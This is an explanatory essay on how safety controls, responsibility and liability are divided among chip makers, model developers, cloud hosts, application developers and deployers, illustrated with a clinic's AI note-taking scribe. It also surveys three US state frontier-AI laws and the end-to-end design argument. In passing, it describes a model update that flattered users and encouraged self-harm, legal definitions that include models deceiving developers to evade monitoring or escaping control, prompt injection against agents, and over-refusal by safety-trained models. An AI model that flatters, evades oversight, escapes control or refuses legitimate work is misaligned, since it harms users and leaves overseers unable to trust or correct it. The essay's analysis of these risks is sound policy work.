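# Where safety controls and accountability sit when products are built on general-purpose AI models

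## The layers of a product built on a general-purpose model

A general-purpose model, often called a foundation model, is an AI model that a company has trained on broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks. OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are among the best-known families. Much of the AI that people use at work is a product that a different company has built around one of these models. Lawyers and engineers describe this arrangement as a stack of layers, each of which relies on the one below and connects to it through a defined interface. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a law review article, lists four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. The organisation that puts an application to use, usually called the deployer, and the person who uses it come after these layers. "Upstream" means nearer to the making of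 the model, and "downstream" means nearer to its final use.

Firms at different points in this chain can observe and change different things. This is why people disagree about which firms should prevent harm and which should be held accountable for it when prevention fails.

### One request, down to the model and back

Suppose a hypothetical small clinic in England buys a note-taking product of the kind described in NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*. The software records a consultation, turns the speech into text and drafts a clinical note. It may also write referral letters or suggest clinical codes. The seller is a small firm that has never trained a language model. It rents one from a cloud company through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. A third company made the model. Similar products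 exist. Singapore General Hospital's scribe, which features in *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o without fine-tuning (further training to adapt the model to the task).

A doctor records a consultation in which a patient describes dizziness and the doctor says she will lower the dose of nebivolol, a blood-pressure drug. The firm's software transcribes the recording and places the transcript inside a longer message. The message begins with the system prompt, which contains the firm's standing instructions to use certain headings, keep British drug names and not propose a diagnosis. The firm sends the same instructions every time. The software then sends the message to the cloud company.

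The cloud company is the host, which means it runs the model on its computers and answers requests. It checks which account is paying, passes the text through filters and feeds it to the model. Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud, checks prompts and answers for harmful content in real time and lets every customer adjust the severity at which the filters act. The host knows the note-taking firm as a customer, but it does not know who the doctor is and knows only what the transcript reveals about the patient.

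Months earlier, the model developer trained the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and delivered a copy to the host. On Amazon's cloud, AWS keeps these copies in accounts that its own staff operate and the model developer cannot enter. Microsoft likewise does not make customers' prompts and answers available to OpenAI. The model developer may therefore never see the draft its model produced.

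The answer passes back through the host's filters to the firm's software, which formats it as a note. The doctor reads, corrects and signs it. This review matters because the draft can contain errors. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, cardiologists who used a scribe in Dutch report that it turned pantoprazole, a stomach drug, into a word meaning "plant care", and nebivolol into a remark that the patient was having no fun. They also caught a draft that advised a patient to continue chemotherapy, which is outside a heart clinic's remit. Someone reading the cloud company's traffic might well have noticed the "plant care" error, but the chemotherapy advice would have looked like a normal sentence.

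| Party in the example | Content | Identity | Purpose | Result | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor (user) | The consultation and the draft | The patient, in person | Known | The draft beside what was said; often the patient's later health | The note, and whether to sign it |
| Clinic (deployer) | Records, audits, incident reports | Staff and patients | Known | Errors and complaints over months | Choice of product, staff access, rules for human review, links to the record system |
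| Note-taking firm (application developer) | Transcript, system prompt and draft, within its contract | The clinic's accounts; patients through the transcript | Known in general | The draft and perhaps the edits; rarely the outcome | System prompt, tools, its own filters, choice of model, the clinic's access |
| Cloud company (host) | Prompts and answers as they pass; stored copies for some models | The firm's account | A guess from the text | The answer, but not its use | Filters, logging, the firm's access |
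| Model developer | Usually nothing while another company hosts | Usually nothing below the host | Broad categories of use | Complaints and reports | Weights, trained behaviour, usage terms, supply of the model |
| Chip maker | Nothing | Its own buyers | Nothing | Nothing | Supply of hardware |

Some of these entries depend on contracts, which change over time. In June 2026 AWS made access to certain models conditional on a setting that let it store customers' traffic and share it with the model developer. By October it had stopped sharing the traffic. AWS's *Data retention* describes a newer setting under which Amazon keeps the traffic for up to 30 days and its own staff may review it. The model developer requires human review as a condition of supplying the model. Customers who don't allow any storage get an error message instead of an answer, unless they have an exemption. At the time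 the rule covered two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1.

Anthropic sets a default 30-day minimum for data retention on the models listed in its *Covered Models*, on every cloud that offers them. The list is for models whose capabilities go substantially beyond earlier generations and raise the risk from misuse. Anthropic is now rolling out an alternative for business customers, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The customer can store the data in its own cloud account, Anthropic's automated systems scan it for misuse, and the warnings go to the customer's staff. The job of reading suspicious traffic can therefore move from Anthropic to the customer without any change to the model.

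### The safeguards and where they sit

A safeguard is any measure that prevents, detects or limits harm. The earliest is filtering the training data, which means leaving out dangerous material so that the model never learns it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that filtering has markedly reduced models' knowledge of topics relevant to biological weapons, though one attempt on an OpenAI model did not work. Filtering seems to do little about simpler tendencies such as toxic language. One filtering method used less than 1% of the computing power that training the model took, but it discarded many harmless documents. The developer can then train the model to refuse certain requests. These refusals are part of the model's weights, so every product built on the model starts out with them.

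Filters are separate programs that check requests before they reach the model, or answers before they reach the customer. The host usually runs them, and an application developer can add its own. Anthropic suggests that business customers use Claude itself as a moderation filter, and calls those customers "a second line of defense".

The host or the model developer usually handles account monitoring, which looks for patterns over many requests. OpenAI's *Safety checks* sets out the steps for firms that buy GPT-5 and later models directly from OpenAI. Classifiers sort requests by risk. A firm that repeatedly crosses a high threshold gets an error and a warning email, and if the requests continue, usually for seven days, OpenAI cuts off the whole firm. OpenAI therefore recommends, but does not require, that firms attach a scrambled identifier for each end user, so that it can block one person.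 Without identifiers, one misbehaving user of the note-taking firm's product could leave every clinic without the service. Microsoft lets approved customers opt out of human review and the storage that goes with it, though automated checks may continue.

Usage terms are rules that a model developer or host writes into its contracts. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers people who reach Claude through a cloud company and the end users of other firms' products. If the output recommends a treatment or a dose, the policy requires a qualified person to review it first and the user to tell the patient about the AI. That clause covers an AI scribe that proposes a drug, but probably not one that only writes up what the doctor decided.

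Tool permissions determine what the software may do besides produce text, such as open a patient's record, write to it or send a letter. The application developer and the clinic usually set these permissions between them. NHS England advises buyers to ask whether the user keeps manual control over what the product writes into other systems.

Human checks sit further downstream. NHS England tells clinics to make sure users approve every output before anyone acts on it, and to collect their own monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. These checks matter because every one of the six products compared in *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* left something out at least once.

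The last layer consists of defences outside the product. An email scanner, for example, can catch a fraudulent message in the same way whether a person or a model wrote it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of screening orders for synthetic DNA, and finds little concrete evidence so far on how well most such measures work against AI-related harm.

Engineers call the use of several imperfect safeguards together "defence in depth". The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) illustrates it with slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in another. In the clinic's case, the safeguards belong to four organisations, none of which can inspect them all.

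### Preventing harm, having a duty, paying

Suppose the doctor said she would lower the dose of nebivolol, but the draft note raises it. She signs the note without noticing, and the patient collapses. "Whose fault is it?" is at least three separate questions, though people tend to ask it as one.

One question is who could have prevented the harm. The doctor could have read more carefully, the note-taking firm could have highlighted every change of dose for confirmation, and the model developer might have trained a more accurate model. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* gives some reason to look at both companies. Its experiments in an intensive care unit found that the wording of the prompt made a large difference to the notes, and that different models given the same prompt produced different results.

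Who had a duty to prevent it is a separate question. That duty, usually called responsibility, comes from law, contract or professional rules, and several parties can hold it at once. NHS England requires the suppliers on its register to build in safeguards against misuse. Its *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* says that NHS organisations "remain responsible" for safe deployment. NHS England also tells clinicians that they are professionally responsible for the information a scribe collects for them.

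Accountability is the duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. The doctor may have to explain herself to a professional regulator. If the cloud company's filters failed, it would have to explain the failure to the note-taking firm under their contract, but it might not owe the patient an explanation.

Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm, and it can fall on a party that did nothing wrong. NHS England warns that health organisations may be liable for claims over AI products, particularly where their duty of care is "non-delegable", meaning that they keep it even when someone else does the work. It advises them to agree the supplier's share of liability by contract. Contracts can also place responsibility on the customer. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* makes customers responsible for whatever they and their end users generate. *AI‑enabled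 ambient scribing in the NHS*, by the law firm Ashfords, notes that there is little case law, so it is hard to predict how an English court would divide liability for a faulty note.

The party that could have prevented an error may not be the one that should pay for it. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, points out that a small business selling directly to customers may lack the power, access or capability to deal with every risk in what it sells. The note-taking firm is such a business. A regulator could require it to prevent dosage errors, and a court could make it pay for one, but neither could enable it to retrain the model. It could still add checks or stop selling the product. Showing that a firm could have prevented an error is not enough to show that it should pay, or vice versa.

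### One model under thousands of products

Software firms have long built products on other people's work. Brown notes that one widely used machine-learning framework depended on more than 130 outside libraries, and clinics had dictation software for years before language models arrived. A general-purpose model differs from these ordinary components. The maker of a dictation program knew what the program was for, and could therefore specify correct behaviour, test for it, and tell buyers what the product did not do.

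A general-purpose model has no such fixed function. The same model that drafts the clinic's note can also write computer code or discuss a tenancy dispute, and the company that trained it cannot list in advance everything that people will build with it. Brown argues that the novelty, complexity and rapid change of AI models make it difficult even to specify their features precisely. This open-endedness carries over into the finished product. NHS England warns that a user who types free-form instructions into a scribe may, perhaps unintentionally, get output beyond the tool's intended purpose. It asks suppliers to guard against users prompting the scribe for diagnoses, which older dictation programs could not make.

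The scale has also changed. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) used more than 13,000 public documents to chart the links among roughly 9,700 organisations. The map misses private deals and is densest around the 36 model developers where the search began, but it gives some idea of how many parties may have contributed to one product. Cen and colleagues warn that responsibility becomes fragmented when so many organisations build a system together. Meanwhile, the products rely on the same few models. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out tasks, found that almost all of them relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini.

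Sharing a model can both harm and help safety. If an update makes the model worse at drug names, every scribe that adopts it may get worse in the same week. A repair can spread just as fast, and evaluators can concentrate on a handful of models instead of thousands of products. But they cannot learn from the model alone how it will behave under the note-taking firm's system prompt, in a noisy consulting room, with a doctor who is running late.

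### Three arrangements that move the boundaries

The clinic's product is built on a closed model, meaning that only the developer and the hosts it chooses have the weights. Other arrangements put the boundaries between layers in different places.

An integrated firm owns both the model and the application. OpenAI, for example, trains the model behind ChatGPT and runs the chatbot. It can therefore connect a user's account with the conversation, and if something goes wrong it can change the weights, the system prompt or the filters without another company's permission. But owning the application doesn't give it a better understanding of the clinic. If the doctor pasted her transcripts into a general chatbot, the note-taking firm would no longer be involved, and its knowledge of how clinics work would be lost. A single organisation can also be both application developer and deployer, as Singapore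 General Hospital is because it built its own scribe. The hospital knows its own clinics well but has no control over the weights of GPT-4o.

Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model. The note-taking firm could host such a model on its own computers, so that patients' words need never reach a cloud company. But the developer loses most of its control over the model once it releases the weights. Casper and colleagues contrast two cases from OpenAI. When an April 2025 update of GPT-4o turned out to flatter users and encourage self-harm, OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month.

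The developer also cannot monitor how people use their copies, and users can switch off any filter that sits outside the weights. The safeguards left to the developer are mostly applied before release, such as choosing training data and testing the model. A conscientious note-taking firm could keep every safeguard in place, but if a firm did not, no upstream company could cut off its model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it is unclear who should be accountable when someone modifies a model for harmful purposes.

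An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, often by calling other services. Suppose the next version of the scribe books the follow-up appointment, orders a blood test and sends the new prescription to a pharmacy. The pharmacy receives a request that looks like any other from the clinic, and its staff cannot see the conversation that led to it. The model also reads text that these services send back, and an attacker can hide instructions in that text, which is called prompt injection. According to developers' own figures in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, these attacks succeed less often than they used to, but still at a relatively high rate.

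A doctor's signature at the end is no longer enough, because the agent may have acted by then. The clinic has to decide which actions need approval beforehand, and the services that receive the agent's requests may need their own limits. Anthropic already has a similar requirement for physical equipment, where the machine or an independent controller must enforce limits on dose or speed regardless of the model's output. For agents in general, practice is inconsistent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found that builders frequently leave some safety responsibilities to users instead of documenting built-in protections. Of the systems it covers, only ChatGPT Agent cryptographically signed its requests, which lets the receiving service verify where they came from.

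### Four views of who should act

One view places the main safety duties on the model developer, because a flaw in the weights can affect every product built on the model and the developer is best able to fix it. A second view puts the controls in the application and the setting where it is used, because people there know what the product is for and can recognize, for example, a wrong drug dose. A third treats the model as neutral infrastructure, like a telephone network or an electricity supply. On this view, the operator should serve all lawful customers, and responsibility for misuse should fall on the people who commit it and the authorities who pursue them. A fourth view divides the duties among all the parties according to what each can see and change, and requires them to share the information needed to carry out those duties.

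## The case for placing safety duties on the model developer

People who want the main duties placed on the model developer are usually concerned about harms that are rare, very large and hard to undo. Their standard example is a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. They agree that a doctor should read her notes before signing them, but they argue that a model can have a few abilities too dangerous to offer to anyone, and that the company that trains the model can deal with those abilities earlier than anyone else, and for more people.

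### Why start with the weights

Suppose someone steals a login to the clinic's note-taking product and asks it how to make a virus more lethal. The note-taking firm wrote its filters to catch things like unrequested diagnoses. It may never have considered such a request, and it probably employs nobody who could tell a dangerous answer about virology from a harmless one. But if the model developer kept the relevant material out of the training data, or trained the model to refuse, the attempt will probably fail anyway, both in this product and in every other product that uses the model, including those whose makers never considered this risk.

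Much of the argument is that the developer can act before other firms can. It chooses the training data and usually controls who can use the model until release. It can test an unfiltered version that has not yet been trained to refuse requests, and so find out what the model can do, including tasks the released version would refuse. If the results are bad enough, the developer can train the model further or withhold it. The note-taking firm rents a finished model and can test it only through an API, with the host's filters in place. Other firms can alter the weights of an open-weight model, but only after release, when nobody can recall the copies.

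There are also few developers. Cen and colleagues began their supply-chain map with 36, and a regulator could get to know them all. The regulator would struggle even to list the firms that build on these developers' models, and many of those firms could not answer a specialist's questions about the weights.

Finally, a fix to a shared model reaches every product that adopts the new version, and the note-taking firm does not need to know there was a problem. A product that stays on the old version does not get the fix, and a change that improves one product can make another worse.

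Only the developer, or someone the developer gives access to, can test a closed model before release, so any duty to do that testing must fall on one of them. The small number of developers is a weaker reason, because it is a matter of convenience and could change if training a capable model became much cheaper.

### Whether safety can be a property of a model

In a 2024 essay, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI safety is not a property of models. Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that the essay made some important points and some incorrect ones. O'Keefe argues that safety is sometimes a model property in the sense that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model. Other interventions belong in the surrounding system or the setting where people use it. O'Keefe thinks that choosing the best place to intervene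 takes skill, and that blanket statements ruling out the model or the system are unhelpful.

This reply shifts the question from what safety is to where to act, and the two questions can have different answers. Whether a bottle of tablets harms a child depends on where the parents leave it, but manufacturers still fit child-resistant caps. Similarly, someone can accept that the harm from an AI system depends on its setting and still think that the model's weights are sometimes the best place to prevent it. O'Keefe's summary doesn't give a rule for identifying those cases.

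Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that "capability control", which means limiting what a model can do, should be a separate goal from alignment, which means making a model follow human intentions and values. Developers currently pursue both in the same stage of training. Siddiqui and colleagues think this is a mistake because alignment depends on context. An answer that is appropriate in a classroom may be unethical or illegal elsewhere, so an aligned model has to judge the situation. Attackers exploit this by lying about it, for example by presenting a harmful request as an educational exercise.

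A hard limit applies in every context, so an attacker can't get around it by lying about the context. Siddiqui and colleagues give the example of detailed practical guidance on making human pathogens more lethal, which they would prohibit in this way. The aim is to stop anyone from getting this ability out of the model, whether through ordinary use or deliberate attack.

Siddiqui and colleagues admit that no current method achieves this. Filtering the training data works only if the developer finds nearly all of the relevant documents, and the model may still work out the dangerous information from harmless documents. Training a model to refuse harmful requests mostly suppresses an ability without removing it. "Unlearning" methods try to delete specific knowledge after training, but they can leave traces that allow the model to recover it. Developers can also attack their own model during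 training and teach it to resist, but the model often remains open to attacks that differ slightly from the ones they tried. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore recommend combining these methods with filters and limits on tools in the finished product.

The paper supports placing safety duties on the developer, but not all of them, since other parties can also add filters and tool limits.

The paper also gives a reason to keep the list of forbidden abilities short. Safety training can make a model worse at ordinary tasks or make it refuse harmless requests. Siddiqui and colleagues conjecture that most of this loss comes from limiting capabilities and little from alignment proper, though they have not measured the split. If they are right, each new prohibition makes the model less useful to every customer. The loss would be greatest in fields such as virology, where a vaccine researcher needs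 much of the same knowledge as an attacker.

### Three state laws

Three US states have written a version of this view into law. The European Union also puts duties on model developers, within a wider scheme that divides duties along the chain. The state laws share most of their wording, and all of them concern "frontier models". *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the California law in AGORA, a database of AI laws, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A company that trains one is a frontier developer. If the company and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, it is a "large" frontier developer and has further duties.

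The laws address "catastrophic risk", which they define narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft.

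| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Signed 29 September 2025; in force since January 2026 | Signed 19 December 2025; amended 27 March 2026; in effect from 1 January 2027 | Signed 6 July 2026; in effect from 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Who is covered | Frontier developers; most duties fall on large ones | Same | Same |
| What they must publish | A safety framework (large developers); a report with each new or substantially changed model | Same | Same, but the framework only from 1 January 2028 |
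| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year from 1 January 2028 (large developers) |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |

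The central document is the safety framework, in which a large developer explains how it decides that a model has become dangerous, how it responds, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, how it uses outside evaluators and how it manages risks from its internal use of the model. The report that comes with each new model covers simpler matters, such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also include summaries of their risk assessments and the results in this report.

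None of this specifies how safe a model has to be. The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 noted that the bill sets no standards for these disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they handle catastrophic risks. Once a large developer has published a framework, it must follow it, and the state can seek a penalty if it does not. Because the company writes the commitments that the state enforces, a cautious company's lawyers have a reason to promise little. New York's version, in New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), slightly counters that incentive by requiring the framework to describe the company's practices "in detail", words that California's law lacks in the corresponding provision.

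New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the amendment the governor had negotiated followed in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note from the law firm Wiley. *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, a summary from the law firm Fisher Phillips, describes the final law as narrower and less punitive than the bill the legislature passed in June 2025. The final law still creates an office within the state's financial regulator that can write further rules and request more reporting. Large developers must file a statement with this office every two years and share its running costs.

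The two later laws also set shorter reporting deadlines. California requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. New York allows 72 hours, which can start as soon as the developer has enough information to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Critical incidents include actual catastrophic harm, a loss of control that injures someone, and theft of the model's weights that leads to injury or death. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring also counts, even if nobody is hurt, provided that this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

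The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds an audit requirement. A large developer must hire an independent auditor every year and give it access to unredacted documents. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies this requirement as the notable difference from the other two states. An earlier draft of California's bill would have required yearly audits from 2030, but the legislature removed the clause, according to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025).

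The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has done what the law requires, which includes following its own framework, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The auditor does not have to judge whether the model is safe, so a developer with a weak framework and good records could pass. Still, the Illinois law is the only one of the three that requires an outsider to regularly check a developer's conduct against its written framework.

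The penalties are small for companies of this size. One million dollars is 0.2% of the minimum revenue for a "large" developer. In all three laws, the penalties for breaching the publishing and reporting duties apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law but does not face that fine. Only the state's attorney general can sue for these penalties. The publicity may matter more to a large company than the money, although incident reports are exempt from public-records requests.

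Laws in three states can still have a wide effect. In Dougherty's (2026) report on the Illinois signing, lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market. A developer is unlikely to train separate models for different states, so any changes these laws bring to a model will probably reach customers in other states too.

### A voluntary accord in Washington

The federal government has so far relied on promises. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that on 29 September 2026 President Trump published the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia had signed. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) The accord is voluntary and contains four commitments, which originally had no dates.

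The dates came in December, after the companies met with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates and names SpaceX in place of xAI. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported in the autumn that the White House was considering whether to make the accord legally binding.

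The meeting illustrates the argument from small numbers, since the government could agree dates with all the signatories in one sitting. But neither Microsoft nor Amazon is a signatory, and both host other companies' models for many application developers.

### What these rules leave untouched

None of this covers the doctor's faulty note about nebivolol, which harms one patient and involves a transcription error, a kind of incident that the state laws do not list. If an update made the model worse at drug names and patients in 60 clinics were injured, that would still not be covered. The injuries might not count as a single incident, and they would involve no weapon, crime or loss of control. One of the main arguments for placing duties on the developer is that a single flaw in the weights can spread to every product, yet the laws based on this view do not cover the most ordinary example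 of such a flaw.

Firms that alter other developers' models are also mostly not covered. California and New York define a frontier developer as someone who has trained a frontier model and has themselves used the required amount of computing power to train it. That amount includes any fine-tuning the developer applies to an earlier model. On the most natural reading, though, a company that fine-tunes another developer's finished model with a modest amount of computing power is not covered, even if its changes weaken the safeguards. Illinois's definition is worded a little differently but probably has the same effect.

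A similar problem arises if a firm builds an agent from several smaller models, each below the threshold, because nobody in that chain would have duties under these laws. If one of the components is a frontier model, the laws exclude harm to which it "did not materially contribute". If it did contribute, its developer keeps the duties and the firm that assembled the agent acquires none. New York's law also preserves a large developer's right to argue that another person or factor was responsible for the harm.

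The model developer has to report incidents that it discovers, but if another company hosts the model, the developer may never see the conversation in which something went wrong. None of the three laws requires the host or the application developer to tell the model developer about the incident.

### The objection that this approach blocks too much and catches too little

One criticism of model-centred governance is that it restricts too much. A limit built into a model's weights applies to every user, so a refusal meant to stop a poisoner also stops a toxicologist. Heavy duties on anyone who trains a model could also discourage research and favour the largest companies, which can best afford compliance staff.

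The other complaint is that placing safety duties on the developer does too little. Critics argue that most harm comes from the way a model interacts with other software, with staff and with the rules of the place where people use it, so a laboratory test of the model alone will miss much of this. Users also behave in ways that testers did not expect, for instance by holding very long conversations in which the model's safety training gradually becomes less effective. Reducing a hazard in one component may therefore not reduce the harm that people suffer. For example, it helps if a model refuses to make sexual images of a real person without that person's consent, but the abuser may have another tool, and the victim also needs websites that remove the images quickly and a school or police force that knows how to respond.

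Critics also doubt that developers should decide which risks matter. Developers know a lot about models but relatively little about hospitals or schools, and they have a commercial interest in the decision. If they decide alone, they may focus on the risks their own engineers know how to measure.

Supporters of the developer-centred view can answer the first complaint fairly well when it is aimed at the state laws. The three laws mainly require disclosure, and none of them prohibits any application or requires a regulator's approval before a model is released. The excessive refusals are real, but they result from training choices that developers were already making before the laws existed. The complaint is stronger against the hard limits that Siddiqui and colleagues want. A developer could supply vetted laboratories with a less restricted model, but safety would then depend on checking who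 the customer is, and a stolen login would be dangerous again.

The reply to the second complaint is that nobody meant these duties to cover every harm. All three laws state that their duties add to those under other law, so the clinic, the doctor and the note-taking firm remain as responsible as before. Supervising a few developers also need not take much money away from other work, since New York and Illinois charge the developers for the cost. Whether the duties miss "most" harm depends on how one counts it. Wrong doses are surely far more common than attacks with engineered viruses, but one successful attack could kill more people than years of wrong doses. How much weight that deserves depends on how likely such an attack is and how much the model adds to the attacker's chances. People who study the question disagree about both.

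This reply is reasonable, but it narrows the case for developer duties to a short list of extreme dangers, and someone else still has to deal with the nebivolol. It also largely fails to answer the complaint about who chooses the risks. Under all three laws the developer still sets its own thresholds, and even the Illinois auditor, whom the developer selects and pays, has no duty to report that those thresholds are badly set.

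## The case for placing controls in the application and its setting

People who want the main controls in the application, or in the place where it is used, think that most harm from AI is more like an error in a doctor's draft note than a request for help with a virus. A note that says "increase nebivolol to 5 mg" is not dangerous in itself and would be correct for many patients. Only someone who knows what the doctor decided can tell whether it is wrong. Much of the reasoning for this position comes from an argument about computer networks that is more than forty years old.

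### The end-to-end argument

Engineers who build a system in layers have to decide which layer should do each job. In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) argued that a network cannot do some jobs completely and correctly on its own, because those jobs need the knowledge and help of the applications at its two ends. They called this the end-to-end argument, and added that doing part of such a job inside the network may still improve performance.

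"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" uses as its main example a program that copies a file from computer A to computer B. The program reads the file from A's disk and hands it to the network, which splits it into packets and carries them to B, where the program reassembles the file and writes it to B's disk. The copy can go wrong if A's disk returns bad data, the software makes a copying mistake, a processor or memory chip has a brief fault, the network loses or alters a packet, or either computer crashes halfway through.

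Even if the network's engineers add a check to every link and make the network almost perfectly reliable, they have dealt with only one of these threats. A careful program therefore still has to check the file itself. It can use a checksum, a short number calculated from the file's contents that will almost certainly change if the contents change. After the transfer, the program reads the new copy back from B's disk, calculates its checksum and compares it with the original's. If the two differ, the program starts again. This check catches damage from any of these sources, including the network, so the final copy's correctness no longer depends on the network's own guarantee.

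Saltzer and colleagues describe a case at MIT in which gateways connected several local networks, and the system checked each packet on every hop between them. Programmers knew about these checks and assumed their data was safe. But nothing protected the data while it was in a gateway's memory, and one gateway developed a fault that swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes. People repeatedly sent an operating system's source files through that gateway. Some were corrupted, and their owners had to compare them by hand with old printouts.

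Saltzer and colleagues nevertheless thought it "too simplistic" to conclude that the lower layers should do nothing. They imagine a network that loses one message in 100. All the messages in a 100-message file will arrive about 37% of the time, so the program will need nearly three attempts on average. For a 1,000-message file, it will need about 23,000 attempts. The final check would still stop the program from accepting a damaged copy, but the transfer would practically never finish. Making the network more reliable solves this problem, and it need not be perfect because the final check will catch the remaining errors.

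"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" also warns that a shared layer can impair some of the applications that use it. In a live phone call, a short gap in the sound is better than a delay, since the listener can ask the speaker to repeat a sentence. In a recorded message, accuracy matters more, because the listener can't ask. The network carries the same kind of data in both cases, and no single treatment suits both. The end-to-end argument is therefore "not an absolute rule", and a designer has to identify the endpoints carefully.

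### What this did for the internet

The internet's designers largely followed this approach. Blumenthal and Clark (2001), in *Rethinking the design of the Internet*, explain that the routers in the middle of the network do a simple, general job, while email, the web and games run on computers at the edge. This keeps the middle cheaper and easier to upgrade, and lets people introduce new applications without changing the network.

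The original examples assumed that both ends wanted the transfer to succeed. As more people joined the internet, this became less true. Some sent spam, spread viruses or attacked other people's computers. A strict follower of the end-to-end argument would let the spam arrive and leave the recipient to delete it. Blumenthal and Clark point out that the spam is gone whether it is deleted before or after delivery, but the burden falls on different people. Organisations put firewalls at the edge of their networks to reject suspicious traffic, and some added filters that blocked games or pornography. Engineers had once proposed new functions inside the network to help applications, but now the purpose was often to stop them.

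Ten years later, Clark and Blumenthal (2011) explained in *The end-to-end argument and application design* why many of these defences had moved away from the user's computer. A mail server can compare messages sent to many people, which makes spam easier to recognise. It can also stop a virus from reaching a computer with a weakness that its owner cannot fix. Only measures inside the network can prevent attacks that flood it with so much traffic that nothing else gets through. They had already written in their earlier paper that if only the network can do a job, there is no end-to-end argument for putting it somewhere else.

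Clark and Blumenthal suggest replacing "end-to-end" with "trust-to-trust", so that a function belongs wherever the people at the ends can trust it to be carried out properly. A user who chooses a good mail provider and lets it filter her mail has extended her end of the connection to include that provider. If her employer or internet company forces a provider on her, she may not trust it to do this.

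For the clinic, this version favours the note-taking firm over the cloud company. The clinic chose the firm, can question it and can replace it. The clinic may not know that the cloud company has filters. A filter that blocks any mention of self-harm might protect teenagers who use a chatbot, but it could ruin a psychiatrist's notes. If the cloud company does filter the text, the firm at least needs to know what the filter removed.

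### The phishing email

Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument about misuse in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), whose title states the claim O'Keefe replied to. Their main example is phishing, in which an attacker sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment.

Suppose an attacker asks a model to write to an office worker about an urgent project deadline and tell her to open the attached document. Honest people send emails like this every day, so the attacker doesn't have to trick the model into breaking its rules. The harm is in the attachment or linked page, which the attacker adds later and the model never sees. To reliably refuse to write phishing emails, a model would have to refuse to write any emails, including ordinary marketing. More safety training would not solve this, because the information the model needs isn't in the request.

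Narayanan and Kapoor extend the argument to disinformation and biological weapons. They cite research finding that true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false ones did. Someone could ask a model for accurate news summaries and add the misleading context themselves. They argue that most questions from an attacker building a biological weapon would be about general biology, so a model that could never help would have to refuse all bioengineering requests. They also say that dangerous information is already on the internet and that the hard steps are in the laboratory.

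The biological example is less convincing than the phishing one. A developer can block the few requests that Siddiqui and colleagues would prohibit in every context and still allow most biology. This wouldn't stop every attacker, but it could make an attack harder. If the laboratory steps are the main obstacle, a model that can help a beginner through them is more worrying than one that only repeats what is on the internet.

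The phishing example also has a weakness, because it depends on the attacker dividing the job and giving the model only the harmless part. If he asks an agent to write the email, build a fake login page and collect the passwords, the request reveals what the scheme is for. A careful attacker can still spread the job over several accounts or models, but he has to do more of the planning himself.

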